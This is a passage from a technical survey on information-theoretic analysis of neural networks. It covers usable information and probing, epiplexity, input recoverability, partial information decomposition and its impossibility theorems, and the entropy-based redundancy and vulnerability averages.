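The predictors must be free to ignore their input, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions of a number, with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, it is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains. The notation includes an arrow because usable information depends on direction. For example, a reader with limited time can multiply two large primes easily but would struggle to factor the product, so the primes provide more usable information about the product than the product does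 about the primes.

### The exclusive-or case

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the label Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Let V be the class of logistic predictors, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant and convert the result to a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A logistic predictor can do no better here than ignore both coins. With all weights at zero, it gives each label a probability of 1/2 and has a loss of 1 bit. The average loss is a convex function of the weights, so any point where its slope is zero in every direction is a global minimum. At zero, the slope for the weight on Xᵢ is proportional to the average of (1/2 − Y)Xᵢ, which is zero because Y is independent of each coin. The loss without any input is also 1 bit, so the two coins contain zero usable bits about the label.

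A small ReLU network can compute a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and then h = ReLU(a − 2c), which equals the label. A logistic predictor that reads h with a weight of 20 and a constant of −10 has a loss below 0.0001 bits, and scaling up both numbers together brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

| Variable | Mutual information with the label | Usable by a logistic predictor |
|---|---|---|
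| Both input coins | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Hidden unit a alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Hidden unit c alone | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Units a and c together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Unit h | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The usable bit appears in the first hidden layer, where the label equals the weighted sum a − 2c. Unit a alone determines the label, which is 1 exactly when a = 1. But a logistic predictor given only a cannot separate 1 from both 0 and 2, because its predicted probability can only move in one direction as a grows.

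### Why growth from layer to layer counts as a merit

The rise from 0 bits to 1 violates the data processing inequality, which mutual information always obeys. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage in machine learning. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plaintext does, but in practice a reader must decrypt it to learn the plans. Representation learning relies on the same idea, that a function of an image's pixels can be more useful than the pixels themselves.

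*Data Checklist* (2024) uses a milder description, in which processing makes existing information more usable but creates none, so nothing really violates the inequality. The mathematics is the same either way. If V can match the overall frequencies of the labels, as logistic predictors can, usable information never exceeds mutual information. It can therefore grow through a network only up to the mutual information between the input and the label, which is 1 bit in the example above.

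In one experiment, Xu and colleagues took 20-frame videos of two moving digits and tried to put the frames in order by measuring how well each frame predicted the others. When the digits moved deterministically, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so it could not be used to recover the order. With an image-prediction network as the reader, they could still recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

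### What invariance remains

Usable information is invariant under invertible affine maps if V is closed under them, meaning that applying such a map and then a predictor in V gives another predictor in V. Any predictor on the transformed variable then has a counterpart in V with the same loss on the original, and the inverse map gives the converse. Logistic predictors meet this condition because applying an affine map to their input only changes their weights and bias. Rotating, stretching or shifting a whole layer's activations therefore doesn't change the usable information for a logistic reader.

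Other invertible maps can change the usable information. Replacing the coins (X₁, X₂) with (X₁, Y) loses nothing, since X₁ and Y determine X₂, but it raises the usable information from 0 bits to 1. The choice of V determines which changes count as computation and which are only redescriptions. Every invertible map is a redescription when V contains all predictors. When V contains only logistic predictors, invertible affine maps are still redescriptions, but nonlinear ones can count as computation.

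Practical probes often break even the affine invariance. If the logistic reader of unit h may not use a weight larger than 1, it can extract 0.32 bits. Doubling h and halving the network weights that read it leaves the network's output unchanged, but the reader can now extract 0.55 bits. The weight penalties routinely used in training probes have a similar effect. But limits on the reader also make estimation reliable. Xu and colleagues proved that for suitably simple classes of readers, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, and their worked example for linear predictors caps the size of the weights.

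### How strong should a probe be?

A probe's average log loss on new data estimates H_V(Y|X). Here X is the network's activations, Y is the property the probe predicts, such as a word's part of speech, and V is the set of functions the probe can represent. Many researchers preferred simple probes, arguing that a powerful one might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network had encoded.

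Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the opposite view. They argued that the natural target is the true mutual information between the representation R and the property T. For any probe q with log loss H_q(T|R),

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R).

The gap between the two sides is the probe's average divergence from the true probabilities. A better probe always gives a tighter bound, so one should use the best probe available, however complex. On this view, learning the task is no different from finding the structure in the representation.

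Pimentel and colleagues recognized an awkward consequence of their argument. If different sentences always get different representations, as others later proved for decoder-only language models, the representations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentences do. A perfect probe would then reveal a fact about language but nothing about the network.

Their experiments used strong probes on BERT, a language model that produces a vector for each word in context. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep networks and kept the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT gave more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, its largest advantage was 12%, in English. In Turkish, the estimated gain for parts of speech was −0.13 bits, although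 the true gain cannot be negative because BERT's vector determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. The probes had too little data to extract all the information in the vectors. The experiments were meant to estimate true mutual information, but they measured what particular probes could learn. The paper ended by recommending that the field study how easily information can be extracted.

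Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between a representation rich in knowledge and a probe that learns the task, which Pimentel and colleagues had rejected. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, went further and rejected mutual information as the goal of probing. A code that assigns a unique integer to each sentence has as much mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, but it is less useful. Hewitt and colleagues treated the probe family V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, for instance that part of speech is linearly readable.

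Conditional probing measures what a layer adds for a probe that already has the word's context-free vector. In ELMo, an earlier language model, subtracting this baseline's information about part of speech from a layer's gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. When the probe received the baseline together with the layer, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss between layers was information about the word itself, which the baseline already provided.

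Pimentel later revised the 2020 position in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021), which measures what a reader with given prior beliefs can extract after seeing a given amount of data. This quantity can grow with processing. It can also be negative, because a reader with few examples may be misled. With very little data, BERT's high-dimensional vectors did worse than no representation. As the data increase, the measure converges to V-information under standard conditions. V-information therefore describes a reader who has already found the best predictor in the class, whereas real probes only approximate that predictor.

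### Epiplexity

V-information measures how much uncertainty a reader removes, but not how much the reader has to learn to do so. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of the latter, named from "epistemic complexity". Consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data X, and sample from them, within T steps. Let P* be the one that minimises

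|P| + E[log₂ (1/P(X))],

the length of the program in bits plus the expected length of the data when encoded with its help. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*. The other term at the minimum is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), the part that still looks random. For example, a secure pseudorandom generator can expand a short seed into a long string. The string's Shannon entropy is no more than the length of the seed, but a reader limited to polynomial time sees almost pure randomness and has almost nothing to learn.

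Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks instead. Their simpler estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. A more rigorous one adds up the divergence between a teacher network and a student that learns from the teacher's samples. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two correlate well.

They tested the measure on cellular automata, rows of 0s and 1s that evolve by a fixed local rule. Language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps under each of three rules, all equally short to write down. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, which the models quickly learned to predict, so epiplexity and entropy were both low. Under rule 30 the models made no progress, so entropy was maximal and there was no epiplexity. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, which gave high epiplexity and moderate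 entropy.

Unlike Shannon's total, epiplexity also depends on the order of the data. Models that saw the final board of a chess game before the moves had a harder task than models that saw the moves first, and had higher epiplexity and entropy. After further training, the board-first models were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and better at judging positions. Among the types of data compared, web text had the most epiplexity and small images had the least. Over 99% of the information in the images counted as random.

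Epiplexity has two drawbacks as an observable of a network. It is defined for a dataset and a computing budget, so it measures how much structure training could absorb but not where in the network that structure is. It can also fall as the reader improves. On rule 54, it rose with the computing budget until models that work through intermediate steps became competitive, then dropped abruptly, probably because these models had learned the short rule itself. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) describes a differentiable approximation by Zhang and Levin that can serve as a training objective. The paper finds that, with the total fixed, this approximation favours an even spread over the spectrum, which is a more specific property than structure.

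### How much of its own input a layer preserves

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, used linear decoders as limited readers of single layers in image classifiers. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to many small patches of its input. For each layer, they trained a decoder on 40,000 patches to reconstruct them from the layer's output, and tested it on 8,000. Recoverability is the R² of the reconstruction. Because each decoder inverts only one layer, the method scales to large networks, unlike estimates of mutual information.

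In seven of nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, recoverability fell from close to 1 at the start of the network to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the end (counting only layers whose filters span more than one pixel). Most of this decline reflects the layer's width and the patches it receives rather than learned compression, since layers with random weights gave similar values on the same patches. The trained weights made a small and inconsistent contribution. With four more networks trained on smaller images included, trained weights preserved less than random ones in 10 of 13 networks, but the average difference ranged only from −0.103 to +0.039. The number of directions in which the patches varied, relative to the number of output channels, predicted recoverability better than whether the weights were trained.

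The invariance is partial here too. An invertible affine change of the layer's output leaves the linear decoder's R² unchanged, but rescaling individual inputs can alter it because R² gives more weight to high-variance directions. Mutual information also counts low-variance directions, so the two measures can disagree. Spiridonov and colleagues could compute both exactly in a simplified model with normally distributed patches and added noise. In two layers, the trained filters carried less mutual information than random filters but made the input more recoverable at low noise. Recovery also depends on the decoder's strength. Wider decoders kept recovering more from layers that were real bottlenecks, although the sign of the difference between trained and random weights stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases.

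### Does the result describe the reader or the network?

A logistic reader extracts 0 bits from the two coins, and a reader with a hidden layer extracts 1 bit from the same coins. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats the amount as dependent on both the predictor and the representation. Neuroscientists have a similar worry about strong readers, which *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) describes as "decoding from the retina". A decoder may identify objects from the retina's activity, but that does not mean the retina recognises them.

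The result also depends on the data. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, which requires inferring how much the studies truly differ. On a new distribution of data, a probe's R² for a key intermediate quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The best possible score from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the score from a simple part of the input rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between these limits before the change and 82% after it, so its lower R² does not show that the representation deteriorated.

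The best reply to the objection is that the network contains limited readers of its own. Many classifiers end in a linear layer that turns activations into label probabilities, so a linear probe on the last hidden layer has the same form as the component that reads it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) generalised this in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, which proposes measuring how much information a component could extract by using a probe with the same architecture. They built a probe in the form of an attention head, the part of a transformer that lets one word's representation draw on another's. It extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about a sentence's syntax tree from BERT's best layer. A more constrained probe extracted only 23 bits, and far less could be extracted from an untrained network with BERT's architecture.

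This makes the choice of V less arbitrary but does not settle it. In the exclusive-or network, no single ReLU unit can compute the label from the coins, but the later layers together can. The usable information in the coins therefore depends on whether the reader is the next unit or the rest of the network. One can also use part of the network as the reader, with its weights frozen, instead of training a probe. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) passes hidden states from intermediate layers of a language model through the model's own output layer and measures how much a question improves the prediction of a given answer. The result can rise and fall with depth. It can also be negative, because a frozen reader cannot be adjusted to ignore a misleading input. Rotating an intermediate layer's hidden states can also change the result, whereas a linear probe could be trained to compensate for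 the rotation.

Even a class V that perfectly matches a component shows only what that component could extract. When Pimentel and colleagues replaced their trained probe with BERT's attention heads, none produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. Each head may use part of the syntactic information, or the heads may leave most of it unused.

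## Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The information that a layer carries about a label may be in one unit, in many units at once, or only in a combination of units. The layer's total mutual information with the label does not distinguish these cases. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, give the example of two letters that together convey a message. One letter may contain the encrypted message and the other the key, or both may contain the same plain message. Losing either letter makes the message unreadable in the first case but not in the second.

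Partial information decomposition (PID), which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, tries to split the information about a target according to which sources provide it. In a network, the sources are often neurons and the target is often the label.

### Four atoms and three equations

With two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target T, there are four parts, called information atoms. Redundant information (R) is available from either source. Unique information is available only from X₁ (U₁) or only from X₂ (U₂). Synergistic information (S) requires both sources together. The atoms have to add up to the mutual information terms:

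I(X₁;T) = R + U₁

I(X₂;T) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;T) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

Shannon's theory gives the left-hand sides, which leaves three equations for four unknowns. Suppose a unit reads two fair coins and outputs 1 only when both show 1 (a logical AND). Each coin carries 0.311 bits about the output, and together they carry all 0.811 bits. If R is 0, each coin has 0.311 unique bits and the synergy is 0.189. If R is 0.311, the coins have no unique information and the synergy is 0.5. Both solutions satisfy the equations, so the equations do not determine whether the two coins provide the same 0.311 bits.

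Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, work out how much freedom remains. The equations imply that

R − S = I(X₁;T) + I(X₂;T) − I(X₁,X₂;T).

The right-hand side is the co-information, which depends only on Shannon entropies. Raising R therefore raises S and lowers each unique atom by the same amount. If no atom may be negative, R is at most the smaller of I(X₁;T) and I(X₂;T), and at least the larger of zero and the co-information.

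The non-negative decomposition is unique exactly when one source provides no information about the target, or none beyond what the other source provides. For example, when the target is the exclusive-or of two fair coins, the decomposition consists of one bit of synergy. When both sources are copies of the target, all the information is redundant.

### Rules that supply the missing condition

The simplest rule is minimum mutual information (MMI):

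R = min{I(X₁;T), I(X₂;T)}.

The minimum mutual information (MMI) measure counts all the information that the weaker source carries about the target as redundant. No other non-negative decomposition gives more redundancy or more synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe MMI as a common choice that is standard for normally distributed variables but may be inappropriate elsewhere, except as an upper bound on redundancy. A study that applies MMI to a network's activations, as some work on synergy in language models does, therefore reports the most synergy that a non-negative decomposition allows.

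Critics object that MMI counts information as redundant when sources provide the same amount of it, even if its content differs. For example, if the target is a copy of two independent fair coin flips, T = (X₁,X₂), each flip carries one bit about T, so MMI assigns one bit of redundancy, although each flip reveals a different half of the target. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) share this criticism in *Continuity and Additivity Properties of Information Decompositions* but keep the rule as a benchmark.

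The BROJA rule, named after the initials of its five authors, avoids this result. It defines the unique information of X₁ as the smallest value of I(X₁;T|X₂) over all joint distributions that preserve each source's relation to the target. When T is a copy of the coins, only one such distribution exists, because T determines both sources. Each coin then has one bit of unique information, and the redundancy is zero.

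Another rule, shared exclusions, measures redundancy as the information gained about the target from knowing only that at least one source has its observed value. If both coins show 0, this rules out one of the four outcomes and raises the probability of the true target from 1/4 to 1/3, so the redundancy is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. A fourth rule comes from Hi-Fi, a method for ranking the features that a prediction depends on. Van Santen and colleagues show that its information-theoretic version gives the least redundancy and synergy allowed.

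| Rule | AND: redundant | AND: unique to each coin | AND: synergistic | Copy: redundant | Copy: unique to each coin | Copy: synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BROJA | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Hi-Fi | 0 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All values are in bits, and every row satisfies the three equations. MMI and BROJA give the same values for the AND unit but completely different values for the copy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed rules and find no consensus on which is best.

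### More than two sources

With three or more sources, "redundant" and "synergistic" are no longer separate categories. An atom is defined by the collections of sources that give access to it. Any collection that contains one of these also gives access, so only the smallest ones need to be listed. They form an antichain, a set in which no collection contains another.

*Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (Gutknecht, 2026) uses the example of the atom 1·23, which is the information available from source 1 alone, and also from sources 2 and 3 together, but not from source 2 or source 3 alone. For instance, let X₂ and X₃ be independent fair coin flips, let X₁ be their exclusive-or, and let the target be a copy of X₁. If no atom is negative, the target's single bit belongs entirely to 1·23. The bit is redundant between X₁ and the pair (X₂, X₃), but synergistic within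 the pair.

The number of atoms for n sources is the nth Dedekind number minus two. Dedekind numbers count the patterns of access in which adding sources to a collection never removes access to information. Subtracting two excludes the degenerate patterns, in which either no collection provides the information or it is available without any source. Each non-empty collection of sources gives one equation, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 equations.

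| Sources | Dedekind number | Atoms | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 168 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,581 | 7,579 | 31 |

A full decomposition with six sources has 7,828,352 atoms, and Riedl and Rosas call the full decomposition intractable for six or more sources. Studies of larger systems usually decompose pairs or triplets of sources, or use summary measures that don't require computing individual atoms.

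A redundancy rule supplies the missing conditions by giving the amount of information that any set of collections shares. The atoms follow by subtraction. With three sources, for instance, the atom 1·2 is the information that sources 1 and 2 share minus the information that all three share.

### Three properties that cannot hold together

*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that the right rule cannot be found by requiring it to behave like mutual information. The proof concerns three properties.

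- **Non-negativity.** No atom is below zero.
- **Re-encoding invariance.** Re-encoding a source or the target leaves every atom unchanged.
- **Target chain rule.** If the target has two components, the redundancy about both equals the redundancy about one plus the redundancy about the other given the one: R(T₁,T₂) = R(T₁) + R(T₂|T₁). To get the conditional term, one computes the redundancy separately for each value of T₁ and averages the results. With more than two sources, the rule applies to whatever any set of collections shares.

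Invertibly re-encoding each source separately leaves the decomposition unchanged, but mixing the sources can change it. When the target P is the exclusive-or of two coins, X₁ and X₂, replacing the pair (X₁,X₂) with (X₁,P) turns the one synergistic bit into a bit unique to P. Synergy therefore depends on the choice of sources, and a change of coordinates can remove it. The target counts as a single variable even if it has several components, so invertible maps that reorder or mix those components leave the decomposition unchanged.

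The theorem states that no decomposition has all three properties when there are two or more sources. The proof needs only two independent fair coins, X₁ and X₂, as sources, and their exclusive-or, P. Any two of these three variables are independent, and any two determine the third. The target is the pair (X₁,P), and the chain rule gives two ways to compute the redundant information about it.

If we start with X₁, the redundancy about X₁ is zero because the source X₂ has no information about it. Once X₁ is known, the source X₁ is constant, so it cannot share any information about P. The total redundancy is 0 bits.

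If we start with P, the redundancy about P is also zero, because neither coin alone gives any information about it. Once P is known, each coin determines the other, so each source alone fully determines X₁. The lower bound on redundancy is now 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, so the total is at least 1 bit.

The targets (X₁,P) and (P,X₁) differ only in the order of their components, so re-encoding invariance requires them to have the same redundancy. This contradicts the two totals.

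Liardi and colleagues independently proved a closely related result, that the target chain rule conflicts with the basic axioms Williams and Beer proposed for redundancy. They explain that conditioning on part of the target can create or destroy what two sources have in common. Mutual information avoids the problem because it involves only one source, or one group treated as a single source.

The contradiction follows even from much weaker premises. Matthias and colleagues show that re-encoding invariance can be weakened to invariance under swapping the target's components. Non-negativity can be replaced by two requirements on redundancy: a source with no information about the target shares no such information with other sources, and two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it.

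Any two of the original three properties are compatible. Williams and Beer's own rule is non-negative and re-encoding invariant, while shared exclusions satisfies the chain rule and is re-encoding invariant. To combine non-negativity with the chain rule, Matthias and colleagues built a "chained" decomposition that handles the target one component at a time. It assigns one unique bit to each coin if X₁ comes first, but one redundant bit and one synergistic bit if P comes first. BROJA and MMI, respectively, give these same atoms for a copy of the two coins, and (X₁,P) is a re-encoding of that copy.

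### Two further conflicts

Some researchers want two independent sources to share no information about a target that is a copy of both, as in the BROJA row of the table. Matthias and colleagues strengthened an older theorem showing that, for three or more sources, this requirement conflicts with non-negativity and re-encoding invariance. Let the sources be X₁, X₂ and P, and let the target consist of all three. Each source carries one bit about the target, which has only two bits of entropy, so if the atoms are non-negative, some pair must share information. But any two of the sources are independent and determine the whole target, so the target is a re-encoding of that pair, and the requirement implies that the pair shares nothing. BROJA has all three properties for two sources, but by the theorem no extension to three sources can keep them all.

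Gutknecht found a similar conflict when some of the sources are already known. With three or more sources and non-negative atoms, two ways of handling the known sources that one would expect to agree cannot always do so. The first removes the atoms that the known sources provide and regroups the rest. The second recomputes the decomposition for each value of the known sources and averages the results.

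In the counterexample, the target T and a third source C are independent coins, and the other two sources are the larger and the smaller of T and C. If C is 0, the larger value equals T and the smaller is constant. If C is 1, the roles reverse. Given C, the two sources therefore share no information about T. Without C, their co-information is 0.123 bits, so non-negative atoms require them to share at least that much. Regrouping the atoms keeps this redundancy, but recomputing them given C removes it.

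### What each way out costs

Matthias and colleagues regard re-encoding invariance as the property they would be least willing to give up. Someone's uncertainty about tomorrow's weather, for example, should not depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Without the invariance, the atoms for an image's shape and colour could depend on which attribute the dataset lists first. Liardi and colleagues report that Daniel Chicharro has defended giving it up, on the grounds that the composition of a target has meaning. If each half of the target copies a different source, relabelling the target hides how it was formed. But giving up the invariance would make the atoms depend on more than the probabilities.

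Giving up the target chain rule is easier to defend. BROJA violates it but has a clear interpretation in terms of decisions, in which a source has no unique information if the other source could replace it in any decision about the target. The drawback is that we cannot analyse a composite target in steps. The redundancy about shape plus the redundancy about colour given shape may not equal the redundancy about both, and starting with colour may give a different sum.

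Negative atoms are usually interpreted as misinformation. Suppose that the target is the exclusive-or of two coins, both coins show 0, and two observers see one coin each. All they know in common is that at least one coin shows 0. This leaves three equally likely outcomes, and the target is 0 in only one of them. Their shared knowledge lowers the probability of the true value from 1/2 to 1/3, so the shared-exclusions measure assigns a redundancy of log₂(2/3), or −0.585 bits. Each coin alone provides no information about the target, so its unique information must be +0.585 bits to offset the negative redundancy. That leaves 0.415 bits of synergy, although exclusive-or is the standard example of a purely synergistic bit.

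This interpretation is coherent, but it makes "redundancy between neurons" mean something different from duplicated information. Allowing negative atoms is also not enough to preserve the chain rule, because the weakened theorem still applies. The shared exclusions rule avoids the theorem by assigning non-zero redundancy to sources that have no information about the target. A rule by Conor Finn and Joseph Lizier does the same. If the target is a copy of one coin, their rule assigns one bit of redundancy about the target to that coin and an unrelated coin. Matthias and colleagues place the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a rule that behaves this way.

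A more radical option is to drop the requirement that the atoms add up. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) argues that this requirement is incompatible with synergy when there are three sources. Matthias and colleagues reply that the information X₁ carries about the target is either also available from X₂ or not, so its redundant and unique parts must add up to I(X₁;T) for those names to be meaningful. Without the requirement, it would also be impossible to say what share of the information in a network layer is redundant.

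### Components that do not depend on the choice of target

In *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (2017), Pica, Piasini and colleagues looked for components that are invariant in a different sense, meaning that they stay the same whichever variable is chosen as the target.

Any of three variables X, Y and Z can be the target, and each choice gives four atoms, for twelve in total. These atoms are not independent, because I(X;Y) is the sum of a redundant and a unique atom whether X or Y is the target. The same kind of constraint applies to I(X;Y|Z) and to the other pairs. Five of the six constraints are independent, so all twelve atoms can be built from seven "subatoms". Five subatoms contribute to the same kind of atom whichever variable is the target. The other two can count as redundancy and an equal amount of synergy for one target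 but as unique information for another.

The construction separates two kinds of redundancy. Source redundancy also appears in the mutual information between the sources, and cannot exceed it. Non-source redundancy can exist even when the sources are independent, and it always comes with at least as much synergy. For the AND unit whose inputs are independent coin flips, Pica and colleagues found that all 0.311 bits of redundancy were non-source.

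The numerical examples use BROJA. If the target is a copy of two coins, all the redundancy under BROJA is source redundancy, and it disappears when the coins are independent. Under MMI, the same independent coins have one bit of non-source redundancy. The seven components are thus invariant when the target changes but not when the rule changes. The choice of rule is usually the bigger concern for networks, where the label is a natural target.

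### One rule for each purpose, a better rule, or none

Many researchers choose a rule to suit the question. Riedl and Rosas argue that no rule is universally preferable, and that the choice should depend on the field, the data and the problem. According to Liardi and colleagues, atoms need to be non-negative if they represent amounts of information that can be transmitted, but may be negative in a study of how observations change beliefs. With noisy samples, the atoms should vary continuously with the probabilities. Of the two-source rules that Rauh and colleagues examined, only BROJA was both continuous and additive (the atoms of two independent systems sum to those of the combined system). Choosing a rule this way is reasonable as long as the purpose really determines the rule. It is less reliable when several rules seem defensible, because a researcher can then choose among them after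 seeing the results.

Researchers are also still looking for a better rule. Liardi and colleagues used an automatic theorem prover to find the largest sets of compatible properties among twenty proposed in the literature. For two sources, the known theorems allow a rule with nineteen of these properties, but the best existing rule, BROJA, has sixteen. Either better rules exist or more impossibility theorems remain to be proved. The known theorems already exclude a rule that inherits all the main properties of mutual information.

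One can also rely only on results that hold under every rule. The co-information is always R − S, and the difference between the unique atoms is always I(X₁;T) − I(X₂;T). Van Santen and colleagues add bounds that hold for every non-negative decomposition. For example, a negative co-information guarantees synergy of at least the same magnitude, and a source with more information about the target than the other always has some unique information. With more sources, the average degrees of redundancy (r̄) and vulnerability (v̄) are also the same under every rule. These results are the safest basis for claims about a trained network, because choosing another rule cannot overturn them.

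But these shared quantities miss real differences between systems. Pica and colleagues analyse two systems devised by Ryan James and James Crutchfield, each with three two-bit variables. In the first, each pair of variables shares a separate bit. In the second, all three variables share one bit, and each variable's second bit is the exclusive-or of the other two variables' second bits. The entropies of the single variables, the pairs and all three together are the same in both systems, so no function of these entropies can tell the systems apart. This includes MMI, which uses only mutual information terms. With any one variable as the target, however, BROJA finds two unique bits in the first system, and one redundant and one synergistic bit in the second.

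## Redundancy and vulnerability computed from entropies alone

Different rules for partial information decomposition give different values for individual atoms, but they all give the same average degree of redundancy, r̄, and the same average degree of vulnerability, v̄. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues introduced both averages in *Shannon invariants*, which they posted in April 2025 and later retitled *Shannon observables*.

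The idea comes from statistical mechanics. Physicists can't track every particle in a gas, but they can still calculate global properties such as the average energy. Here, the information atoms correspond to particles, and their degree of redundancy or vulnerability corresponds to energy. The analogy is imperfect because an information atom's size, unlike a particle's energy, depends on which rule someone has chosen. Using averages therefore avoids both the unsettled dispute over which rule to use and the enormous calculation of every atom's size.

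A linear combination of atoms is a Shannon observable if Shannon entropies alone determine its value. It was originally called invariant because its value doesn't depend on the choice of PID. Here a PID is any assignment of values to the atoms such that, for every collection of sources, the relevant atoms sum to the mutual information between that collection and the target. The values can be negative. Re-encoding a source or the target also leaves r̄ and v̄ unchanged, but mixing the sources can change both.

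### Two ways to count sources

Each atom has a list of the smallest collections of sources that give access to it. The atom's degree of redundancy, r, is the number of single sources on that list. Its degree of vulnerability, v, is the number of sources that appear in every collection on the list, because losing any one of these makes the information inaccessible. For example, the atom 1·23 has r = 1 because source 1 is the only single source on its list, and v = 0 because the information remains accessible after the loss of any one source.

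With three sources, the eighteen atoms fall into eight kinds.

| Atom | What gives access to the information | Atoms of this kind | r | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1·2·3 | Any one source | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1·2 | Source 1 or source 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1·23 | Source 1, or sources 2 and 3 together | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Only source 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 12·13·23 | Any two sources | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12·13 | Source 1 together with either of the others | 3 | 0 | 1 |
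| 12 | Only sources 1 and 2 together | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 123 | Only all three sources together | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The average degree of redundancy weights each atom's r by the share of the total information that the atom contains. If X stands for all n sources, Y for the target and Π(α) for the size of atom α, then

r̄ = Σ r(α) Π(α) / I(X;Y),

where the sum runs over all atoms. This seems to require the size of every atom, but a counting argument removes them. The information I(X₁;Y) is the sum of all atoms that source 1 gives access to on its own. The atom 1·2·3 is part of I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) and I(X₃;Y), so adding these three terms counts it three times. The sum counts 1·23 once and 12·13 not at all. In general, it counts each atom exactly r times, and therefore

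r̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X;Y).

The formula for v̄ follows in the same way from conditional mutual information. I(Xⱼ;Y | all other sources) is what source j adds for someone who already has all the others, so it consists of the atoms that are inaccessible without source j. Adding these terms over all sources counts each atom exactly v times, which gives

v̄ = Σ I(Xⱼ;Y | all other sources) / I(X;Y).

The AND unit with two fair coins as inputs shows that the rules can disagree and still give the same averages. MMI treats the 0.311 bits that each coin carries about the output as redundant, and Hi-Fi treats them as unique. Under both rules, r̄ = 2 × 0.311/0.811 = 0.77 and v̄ = 1.23.

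The chain rule simplifies v̄ further, because each conditional term equals I(X;Y) minus the information that the other n − 1 sources carry about Y. Both averages together need at most 2n + 1 mutual information terms, which for six sources means 13 terms instead of millions of atoms. However, the joint term I(X;Y) still involves all the sources at once and can be hard to estimate.

### Reference cases

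Four small systems with three sources show the range of values.

| System | Each source alone | Each source, given the others | Total | r̄ | v̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sources copy the target, a fair coin | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 3 | 0 |
| The target is the exclusive-or of three independent fair coins | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 3 |
| Source 1 copies the target, and the others are unrelated coins | 1, 0 and 0 bits | 1, 0 and 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
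| Any two sources determine the target, but one reveals nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 | 0 |

Any purely unique encoding has the values (1, 1). For example, if the target consists of three independent coins and each source copies a different one, every single-source and conditional term is 1 bit and the total is 3 bits, so both averages are 1.

The last system is a small example of secret sharing. Let the target Y be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let K be independent of Y with the same distribution. The sources are X₁ = K, X₂ = K + Y and X₃ = K + 2Y, with all sums taken modulo 3. Each source alone is uniformly distributed whatever the value of Y, so r̄ = 0. The difference between any two sources determines Y, so removing one source loses no information about Y, and v̄ = 0. All the information about Y belongs to the atom 12·13·23.

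### Why the two averages are not opposites

With only two sources, r̄ determines v̄. By the chain rule, the total information equals both I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁) and I(X₂;Y) + I(X₁;Y|X₂). Adding these two equations and dividing by the total gives r̄ + v̄ = 2.

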